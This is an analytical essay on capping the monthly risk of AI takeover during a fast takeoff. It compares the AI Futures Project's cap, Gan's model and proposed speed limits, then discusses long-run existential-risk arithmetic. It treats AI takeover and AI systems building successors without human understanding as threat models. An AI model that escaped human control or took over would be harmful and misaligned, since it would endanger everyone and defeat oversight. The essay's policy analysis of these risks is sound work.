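The AI Futures Project's example covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that fully automates coding and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of takeover. With the cap, the chance falls to about 40 percent and the United States stays ahead of China. The group says this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. It offers these numbers only as an illustration,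 and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe.

A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard H of −ln(0.6), or 0.51. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so each company may add 0.95 percent a month. This is close to the group's figure, so the group seems to have divided the risk over the 18 months that takeoff would last at full speed. But the cap is supposed to slow the companies down, and the group thinks the United States could tolerate about a year of delay. That would stretch the period to 30 months and lower each company's share to 0.57 percent a month.

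| Length of the period | Monthly risk per company that adds up to 40% | Chance of takeover if each company takes 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.42% | 30% |
| 18 months | 0.95% | 42% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 59% |

Three companies at the cap would therefore create a combined 30 percent chance of takeover within a year. That is about 1 in 1,000 per day, roughly 35 times the constant rate that fits Hubinger's ten percent forecast, though his forecast was for extinction rather than takeover.

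The total risk also depends on the number of companies. If a fourth joined and also took a 1 percent risk a month, the chance of takeover over 18 months would rise from 42 to 51 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the government would have to cut every company's allowance to 0.71 percent a month, so the first three would have to become safer because a fourth had joined.

A company has little reason to accept such a limit alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race in which each company gains from finishing first but bears only part of the risk that its speed adds. In the model, three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule set in their joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. If only one company adopted the slower pace, the others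 would slow down only partway to that pace. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

The AI Futures Project would set the cap at the lowest risk the United States could reach on its own without losing its lead to China, and doesn't argue that a 40 percent risk is acceptable in itself. The cap could be tightened if China adopted similar rules, or relaxed if China sped up. The group admits that 1 percent a month is enormously high compared with the American limit for aircraft. Per hour, it is nearly 14,000 times that limit, for a far worse outcome. But the group thinks companies might find even 1 percent extremely hard to meet, because they would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than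 they expected.

This justification makes the cap look good by comparing its 40 percent risk with the 75 percent risk of an unregulated race. It gives no reason to prefer the cap to an international agreement not to build such systems yet, which the group would also prefer to the cap.

### A fixed cap and a rising risk

The 1 percent is an average. The group expects the early months of takeoff to carry less risk than the later ones, so the highest monthly risk it allows would have to be above 1 percent.

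The cap might have to be much higher. Suppose the hazard rate of each of three companies doubles every three months for 18 months, and the total chance of takeover is 40 percent. Each company's rate then starts at 0.06 percent a month and ends at 4 percent, so the cap has to be 4 percent to allow this. But if all three companies took the full 4 percent every month, the chance of takeover would be 88 percent, higher than the 75 percent at full speed. A fixed cap is therefore either too strict for the last months or too loose for the earlier ones. A cap that started low and rose on a published schedule would fit this path better.

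A rising rate can also reach a fixed cap with little warning. A company at one hundredth of the cap reaches it after about 6.6 doublings, which takes 20 months if the rate doubles every three months and less than seven if it doubles every month. One doubling before it reaches the cap, the company is still at half the limit and seems to have plenty of room. Assessors who look a month ahead would have to predict that last doubling. If they expected no change, they would approve a company that was about to break the limit.

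### When slowing down adds risk

A company that reaches the cap can slow down or make its models safer. Slowing down is not always enough, because every extra month adds state risk, which here is the risk from having models in use. The transition risk from training more capable models stays the same however long the training takes.

Suppose moving to a more capable model carries a transition risk of 3 percent, and the models in use meanwhile carry a state risk of 0.5 percent a month. A company that makes the move in one month takes a risk of 3.5 percent, which breaks a monthly cap of 1 percent. If it spreads the move over six months, it takes a transition risk of 0.5 percent and a state risk of 0.5 percent each month, which meets the cap. But its total risk rises to about 6 percent, so the cap has made things worse unless people use the extra months to make the models safer.

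### Gan's model of a capped takeoff

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds this trade-off into a model of the AI Futures Project's example. AI developers divide their computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against all later models as well as the current one. The hazard rate is

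(state risk per month + transition risk per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of risk.

Progress starts slowly and accelerates, because computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. At full speed, capability covers the first half of its range in 15 months and the second half in three. Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in that second half, and therefore in the last three months. The combined hazard rate climbs from 0.5 percent a month at the start to 120 percent a month at the end. Sustained for a month, that final rate would bring a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Developers at full speed would have a 71 percent chance of getting through the first 15 months safely, and then a 65 percent chance of catastrophe in the last three.

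Gan's cap on the risk of AI takeover is 4.9 percent a month for the three companies together, or 1.6 percent each. He chose it so that developers who slow down only when they reach the cap would finish exactly a year late. At full speed, they would reach it in month 13. The monthly risk would double about three and a half times in those 13 months, then more than four and a half times in the last five months.

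Developers need a great deal of safety knowledge to bring the final model's risk under the ceiling. Without that knowledge, its state risk alone would be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Under the AI Futures Project's stricter limit of 1 percent per company, it would take at least 19 months.

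With a year of permitted delay, developers have 30 months, which is enough in principle. But they must also spend some computing power building the models. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

One plan that can meet both starts with a year in which all computing power goes to safety research. By the end of that year, computing power has quadrupled, so developers can follow the full-speed path with an eighth of it instead of half and use the rest for safety. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe under this plan is 2 percent. If it is only 69 percent as productive, the chance is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

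Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which no company could easily afford. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, developers could start with 7.5 months of safety research and then give customers 39 percent of computing power, and the risk would again be 8 percent. Customers would still lose about half the value of full-speed service over the first two years.

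The low risk comes more from doing so much safety research early than from the ceiling. On its own, a ceiling of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months only guarantees that the chance of catastrophe stays below 77 percent, which is slightly higher than the 75 percent chance at full speed. Developers who reached the ceiling in month 13 and stayed at it until month 30 would face a 56 percent chance of catastrophe in those 17 months alone. Gan notes that a limit on the cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly.

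### Which of the numbers are assumptions

Nobody measured any of the inputs that matter most.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff at full speed | 18 months, 75% risk | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Risk under a cap | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Permitted delay | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate of China's catch-up time |
| Split between state and transition risk | Half each | Gan's assumption |
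| Hazard in the second half of the capability range | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Gan's assumption, in line with past growth |
| Effect of usual safety research | Removes 8.3% of later hazard per month | Calculated from the 40% |

The last row is the most important. Gan treats the AI Futures Project's cap as if it were a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, then works out how productive safety research would have to be for that pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. So the model isn't independent evidence that a year's delay would lower the risk that much. It shows what else would have to be true if the group's judgement were right.

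If safety research achieved nothing, some of the proposed rules would raise the chance of catastrophe. Minimum shares for customers and safety research, set to cause a year's delay, would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. A rule against using recent models for AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most at the end, when state risk is highest. An early pause would still lower the risk by almost 5 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and developers would then spend less time at each dangerous level. This result depends on Gan's assumption that transition risk doesn't rise faster than the speed of progress. If rapid catching up is especially dangerous, the pause could also raise the risk.

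Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when extra time is most valuable. The AI Futures Project would slow down late, when models are more dangerous but also better at helping with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause helps most at the very beginning, when it lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, because everything researchers learn protects against all later models. By month 16, pausing to do the usual amount of safety research adds more risk than it removes.

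The best time to start the pause moves to month 9 if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what people learn early on no longer applies to the final models. But waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent, so starting too early adds little risk. Neither version of this pause is enough to meet the monthly ceiling, because developers return to only the usual amount of safety research afterwards.

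### Who would measure the risk

By November, the AI Futures Project was publishing arguments against relying on such assessments for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that there is no mature science of AI risk assessment, and that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. He expects the assessments to depend on unprincipled judgements, and thinks companies would carry on dangerously with official approval.

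Forecasters disagree enough to make this problem serious. Gan's paper cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe, and a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, but an assessor could reasonably hold any of these views about takeoff. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 5 percent instead of 75, and Gan's timing were right, the combined rate would peak at about 4.4 percent a month. A cap of 1 percent per company, or 3 percent in total, would then hardly slow anyone down. An assessor who believed the 75 percent figure would want to stop the same companies months earlier.

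Because the estimates are averaged, whether a company passes can depend on who the assessors are. If three assessors estimate its monthly risk at 0.1, 0.3 and 3 percent, the average is 1.1 percent and the company fails, though two of the three think its risk is well below the limit. Without the third assessor, the average is 0.2 percent and the company passes. Waiting to see who is right would take too long to help. By the rule of three, confirming a rate below 1 percent a month would take 300 company-months without a takeover, or more than eight years for three companies.

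Companies would have strong reasons to influence the risk assessments. The AI Futures Project conceded in August that it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this pressure, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse because anyone with access can check whether a company obeyed it. One reader told the AI Futures Project that the evaluator METR has deep access to Anthropic only because the company allows it. Anthropic could withdraw that access if the findings became inconvenient. Another reader replied that bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and that AI assessors would need the same. A third said that passing such a law and writing the rules could take four to six years, although others pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

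A monthly cap also gives companies little reason to do research that pays off later. In Gan's full-speed scenario, developers' monthly risk starts at a tenth of his ceiling and doesn't reach it for 13 months. Until then they could ignore safety research without breaking the rule, although they would then reach the ceiling sooner. Safety research does the most good in those early months. The AI Futures Project accepts this objection. A regulator could partly address it by also requiring a minimum amount of safety research.

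Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, without knowing how well the brakes work. He also argues that a company that slows down now shows rivals it is serious, while a promise to stop later is hard to believe. He objects that approving models one by one ignores stolen algorithms, but this objection is weaker against the August proposal, which would cover everything a company does.

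### A rival that doesn't slow down

The cap is supposed to keep the United States ahead of China, so the size of the American lead limits how strict it can be. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying theirs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely.

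A year of delay may not be enough to stay under Gan's cap. Developers would need 25 months if safety research is half as productive as he assumes, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The government would then have to raise the cap or let China overtake. Because the cap fixes the risk, the length of the delay is uncertain. A limit on computing power would fix the delay instead, but the level of risk would then be uncertain.

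*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and never slows down. A monthly cap in the leading country then lowers the risk from its own companies but raises the global risk, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff period and lets a less careful rival catch up when its models are already very dangerous. If both countries instead pause for a year and continue safety research, the global risk falls from 80 to 27 percent, and a two-year pause lowers it to 7 percent.

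Those results assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes. If the second country also finishes, the risk after a two-year pause is 79 percent. An agreement also gets harder to keep over time, because growing computing power lets a country that cheats catch up faster. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader in secret, but two years later it would need less than six.

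### Speed limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would directly limit the speed of AI development. He thinks the right choices can make the risk of disaster very small, and rejects the view that the risk is fixed. He opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. His proposals from November 2026 include risk assessments, mandatory testing and outside evaluators placed inside each company. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

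Under the speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. Anthropic will meanwhile try a voluntary wait of 14 days. Unlike a risk cap, this rule doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a takeover.

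*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay it by about four weeks. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting capability research to 15 percent of each company's computing power, and estimates that this could delay takeoff by about a year if it began in January 2027.

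A rough way to compare these rules is to combine the estimated delays with Gan's figure for safety research, assuming that each delay comes at the start of takeoff:

| Rule | Estimated delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 75% |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 72% |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 60–64% |
| 15% limit on capability research | about a year | 40% |

The figures for the waiting periods are probably too favourable, because much of that delay would come late, when dangerous models are already in use. The 40 percent in the last row is the judgement Gan used to set the productivity of safety research, so it is not a new result. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumed, all the rules achieve less.

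Critics think Amodei's proposals fall far short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, waiting 14 days after each would delay it by only 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop even if its competitors don't. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risk small but doesn't really argue for it.

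Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Larsen and Dean say the year their rule might gain is probably not enough to prevent a takeover. They would use that year to put a more lasting policy in place.

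## Survival over centuries: why a fixed yearly limit is not enough

The AI Futures Project designed its monthly cap for a takeoff lasting a year or two. If three companies each took the permitted 1 percent risk every month for ten years, the chance of avoiding a takeover would be less than 3 percent. Much lower caps have the same problem over longer periods, because at any constant rate above zero, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and the probability of catastrophe approaches 1. A risk of one in a million a year leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten million.

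### How fast the rate has to fall

*High risk, low reward* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at "one in six: Russian roulette". If that is the risk for a full century, H is 0.182, or about 0.18 percent a year. If every later century were equally dangerous, the chance of surviving ten of them would be (5/6)^10, or 16 percent.

If the hazard rate instead halved each century, the total hazard over all time would be 0.182 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.365. The chance of survival would never fall below e^(−0.365), or 69 percent.

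A rate can also fall for ever and still fall too slowly:

| Hazard rate after the first century | Total H | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Infinite | 16% | 0 |
| Falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of its first level | Infinite | 59% | 0 |
| Falls by 1% each century | 18.2 | 17% | 1 in 83 million |
| Falls by 10% each century | 1.82 | 31% | 16% |
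| Halves each century | 0.365 | 69% | 69% |
| Falls to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … of its first level | 0.30 | 75% | 74% |

In the second row, humanity would still have a 7 percent chance of lasting a million centuries, but H grows without limit. In the third row, H is finite but so large that the limit hardly helps.

"For ever" here means only that people never destroy themselves. Natural extinction risk would also add up over millions of years, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that it is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

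Ord calls the goal existential security. According to *What is existential security?* (Aird, 2020), it requires a yearly risk that either keeps trending downwards or is stable and extremely low. Strictly speaking, though, even an extremely low stable risk only postpones the catastrophe. In a passage Aird quotes, Ord recommends bringing this century's risk very low and then gradually reducing it further. The speed of this reduction matters a great deal, as the table shows.

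### Risk in one century and risk over a billion years

Bostrom once argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. He imagined a billion people living on Earth at a time for another billion years, or 10^16 future lives, and multiplied that by the reduction in risk, 10^−8. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects that Bostrom confuses the risk in one century with the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. A tiny change in the cumulative risk may require an enormous change in the risk per century.

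To show this, Thorstad asks what constant risk per century, r, would give humanity even a 10^−8 chance of surviving ten million centuries:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8.

He gives the answer as about 1.6 in a million, but the correct answer is 1.84 in a million, or 1 in 543,000. With his figure, the chance of survival would be eleven times higher than the one he started with. The error doesn't affect his argument, because both figures are roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's one in six.

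The assumption of a constant rate matters much more. A 10^−8 chance of survival corresponds to a total H of 18.4, however that total is spread over time. Humanity would have the same chance if it faced Ord's risk for 101 centuries and no risk after that.

Bostrom's calculation leaves out the risk after this century, but it is nearly right if the rate starts at Ord's level and halves each century. Cutting this century's risk by 10^−8 then raises the chance of surviving a billion years by 0.8×10^−8. Thorstad's calculation uses a constant rate. If the rate stays at Ord's level, the same cut does practically nothing for people a billion years from now, because a later catastrophe would almost certainly prevent them from existing.

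### Why a high risk can make safety work less valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes that if the risk per century is constant and every century that humanity completes has the same value, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20 percent a century, halving this century's risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of completing it. Completing it is worth five centuries on average, this one and four more, so the gain is half a century. If the risk is 2 percent, halving this century's risk adds only one percentage point, but completing the century is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century.

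If the risk is the same in every century, removing this century's risk entirely adds one century to expected survival, however high the risk was. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds a tenth as much time when the risk is 20 percent per century as when it is 2 percent. Even lowering the risk from 20 to 2 percent in every future century would add only 45 centuries on average.

Thorstad applies this to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent. On their most favourable assumptions, this would cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved, because they counted people over the next million years. The cost rises to $50 if the risk of extinction from all causes is 20 percent a century, and to $250 if the money lowers biological risk only in this century.

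The result changes if the later risk is much lower. The next table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent:

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for the case of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula and table give 16. The values are large only when the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity is very unlikely to reach the safe period, so the level of risk in that period makes little difference.

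### Is the danger a temporary peak?

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. On this hypothesis, the present danger is a temporary peak, and its supporters have proposed several ways the period could end.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. He considers whether nations might unite and care about everyone's safety instead of just their own. Several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so uniting would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. By comparison, a drop in risk from 20 percent a century to 0.01 percent is a factor of 2,000.

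Others hope that settling other planets will make humanity harder to destroy. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 for the century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for many millennia.

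AI is the most common explanation offered for a temporary peak in risk, since it could both cause the peak and end it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks civilisation is more than 50 percent likely to reach a robust state, partly because AI with the right goals would block other threats. Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that a strong version of this argument may need, and considers it reasonable to give that version a low probability overall.

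Surviving the arrival of superintelligence would not be enough to secure humanity's long-term survival. If the combined risk from the other dangers on Ord's list stayed at about 9 percent a century, humanity would have a 39 percent chance of surviving ten centuries and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving a hundred centuries. AI would also have to remove those dangers and prevent them from returning.

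*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that a constant rate is the wrong starting point. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. That gives a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The essay considers the first figure plausible and the second much too low. The yearly risk may not stay constant because, for example, a risk from superintelligence may come only once, and superintelligence may turn out to be impossible.

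Uncertainty about the rate also raises the chance of long survival. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure at least ten times too high. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.1 and 0.01 percent a year should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at 18 percent. But both rates are constant, and over 100,000 years the chance falls to about 1 in 44,000. Uncertainty improves the odds of lasting survival only if the rate might fall towards zero. The essay puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5 or 50 percent, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement.

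The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1 percent chance that today's risk is a temporary peak makes reducing it extremely valuable. Thorstad's own table supports this. If there is a 1 percent chance that the peak lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01 percent a century, and a 99 percent chance that risk stays at 20 percent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1.7 centuries on average. That is seventeen times its value under the constant rate alone. In a forum discussion, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the temporary-peak hypothesis could be enough on many assumptions.

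Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that the probability might be far lower than 1 percent. The strong version requires a risk of 10 to 20 percent this century, a fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and then a risk that stays that low for a million or a billion years without exception. Chappell answers that he was explaining how expected value works, and that his 1 percent was an illustration. He is right that calling the evidence for the peak "inconclusive", as Thorstad had done, doesn't justify ignoring it. But Thorstad's list shows how much his opponents still have to argue for, especially that the risk would stay low for so long.

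### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard curve

The best-developed explanation of how the peak in risk could end comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that technological progress can lower total risk even if each advance at first makes the world more dangerous.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress means less time at each level, so less hazard accumulates there. In the example where the rate halves each century, doubling the speed of progress would make the rate halve every 50 years. The total H would fall from 0.365 to 0.182, and the chance of lasting survival would rise from 69 to 83 percent. Permanent stagnation would hold the rate constant and make H infinite. Returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help either if people then went through the same nuclear standoffs again.

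While the rate is still rising, faster progress also makes it rise sooner, so people living at the time may see only the added danger. If the rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary speed-up can't change that. It could still make the catastrophe happen sooner, which matters to anyone who cares about the next few centuries.

This model doesn't explain why the rate should ever fall. A second one adds a policy-maker who can give up some consumption for safety:

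hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β.

Here A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. The exponent α determines how strongly technology raises the risk, and β determines how strongly sacrifices lower it. While people are relatively poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so they give up nothing and the rate rises. As in Jones's model of AI and growth, they value safety more as they get richer, so they give up a growing share of consumption for it and the rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

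Lasting survival depends on several conditions:

- β must be larger than α, so that society could make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.
- The value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough. If each doubling of consumption adds the same wellbeing, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. H is then infinite, as in the second row of the first table.
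- Technology must keep growing fast enough to pay for the sacrifices.
- Policy must balance consumption against safety correctly, though the policy-maker may care less about the future than about the present.

In their simulation, today's risk is about 0.1 percent a year, the same as Stern's figure. It rises for another 25 years or so to a little under 0.2 percent, then declines over centuries. The chance of surviving for ever is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, so a small extra risk from the leap could cancel the gain.

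The leap must also advance safety measures. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexamples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while other technology speeds up. Faster growth then makes the cumulative hazard H infinite when it would otherwise have been finite, so the chance of lasting survival falls to zero.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, in which consumption caused the risk, because most people who worry about extinction worry about technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. In the newer model, technology causes the risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this version withstands his criticism. He also objects that each country has a reason to let others pay for safety, since it benefits the whole world, and this objection is harder to answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI's values might become fixed before people realise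 how large the risk is, so greater wealth would come too late to help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result.

### When progress itself is dangerous

The result also changes if the danger is a transition risk from developing new technologies. If each technology carries a fixed risk, the speed of progress does not change total H. But if doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate, because people make more mistakes when they rush, total H doubles even though the danger lasts half as long. If doubling the speed less than doubles the hazard rate, total H falls.

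In this model, good policy makes it more likely that faster progress is safer, partly because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That assumption is realistic for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but less so for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy.

If all the danger came from new technologies, stopping technological development permanently would be safest. With both kinds of risk, the safest speed is in between. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that this speed is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

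2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on that version, takes this as an argument against any slowdown: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That goes too far, because a pause is not permanent stagnation. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year pause adds about 0.01 to H. If researchers used those years to reduce the risk posed by a dangerous transition from 10 percent to below about 9 percent, the pause would make humanity safer.

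### Clancy's dangerous period with a starting date

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) models a yearly risk that jumps at some future date, when science makes it much easier to design deadly viruses. Faster science improves health and raises incomes sooner, but it also brings that date forward.

He bases the size of the jump on the 2022 forecasting tournament, which asked about pathogens that kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. Converting the median answers to average yearly rates, as with the AI forecasts earlier, gives:

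| Period | Superforecasters, engineered | Superforecasters, other | Experts, engineered | Experts, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.36% | 0.21% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Both groups expected the risk from engineered pathogens to more than double after 2030. The experts' answers also imply a steep fall after 2050, but this apparent peak may only mean that they added too little risk for the extra 50 years. Their rate for other pathogens follows a similar path, and it is hard to see why natural pandemics would become twice as common and then fall by two-thirds.

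Clancy finds that if extinction is impossible, faster science is worthwhile as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 percent of people a year. The forecasts are well below that. Once he includes extinction, the answer depends on whose forecasts he uses, because the experts' estimate of yearly extinction risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, faster science is not worthwhile under the experts' estimate if humanity's long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, and this threshold is vastly higher under the superforecasters' estimate. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

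Whether faster science shortens the dangerous period depends on what ends it. Suppose the period would begin in 15 years and last 60. If all science becomes 10 percent faster and also provides the defences, the period shrinks to about 55 years. If the defences come from something that doesn't speed up, only the start comes sooner, and the period grows to 61 years. Clancy mentions AI developed outside universities as one possible source of such defences.

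### The same limit for a peak and for ever

A yearly limit on existential risk therefore can't be judged without knowing how long it will apply. If humanity takes the full permitted risk every year, the chance of catastrophe is:

| Yearly limit | 20 years | 200 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
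| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Someone might defend a risk of 0.1 percent a year during a 20-year peak if avoiding it were impossible or even more dangerous. If that risk were permanent, it would probably end humanity within a thousand years. The defence also depends on the peak ending on time. People who expect 50 years of danger at this level accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, but the chance is 39 percent if the danger lasts 500 years.

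One solution is to choose an acceptable total risk and lower the yearly limit fast enough that the cumulative risk never exceeds it. A limit that starts at 0.15 percent and halves every 50 years allows a total risk of about 10 percent, however long humanity lasts. A constant limit of 0.15 percent would reach the same total in about 70 years. After five centuries, the falling limit would permit a risk of only about 1 in 700,000 a year, and nobody knows whether people could meet it.

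Nobody alive today can make later generations keep to such a schedule either. Thorstad points out that if the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the risk this century is one in ten, there would have to be no risk in about 100,000 later centuries to bring the average down to that level. Each generation will also be tempted to see its own danger as the temporary peak. If each one restarts the schedule at 0.15 percent, the limit will never fall far enough to keep the total risk finite.
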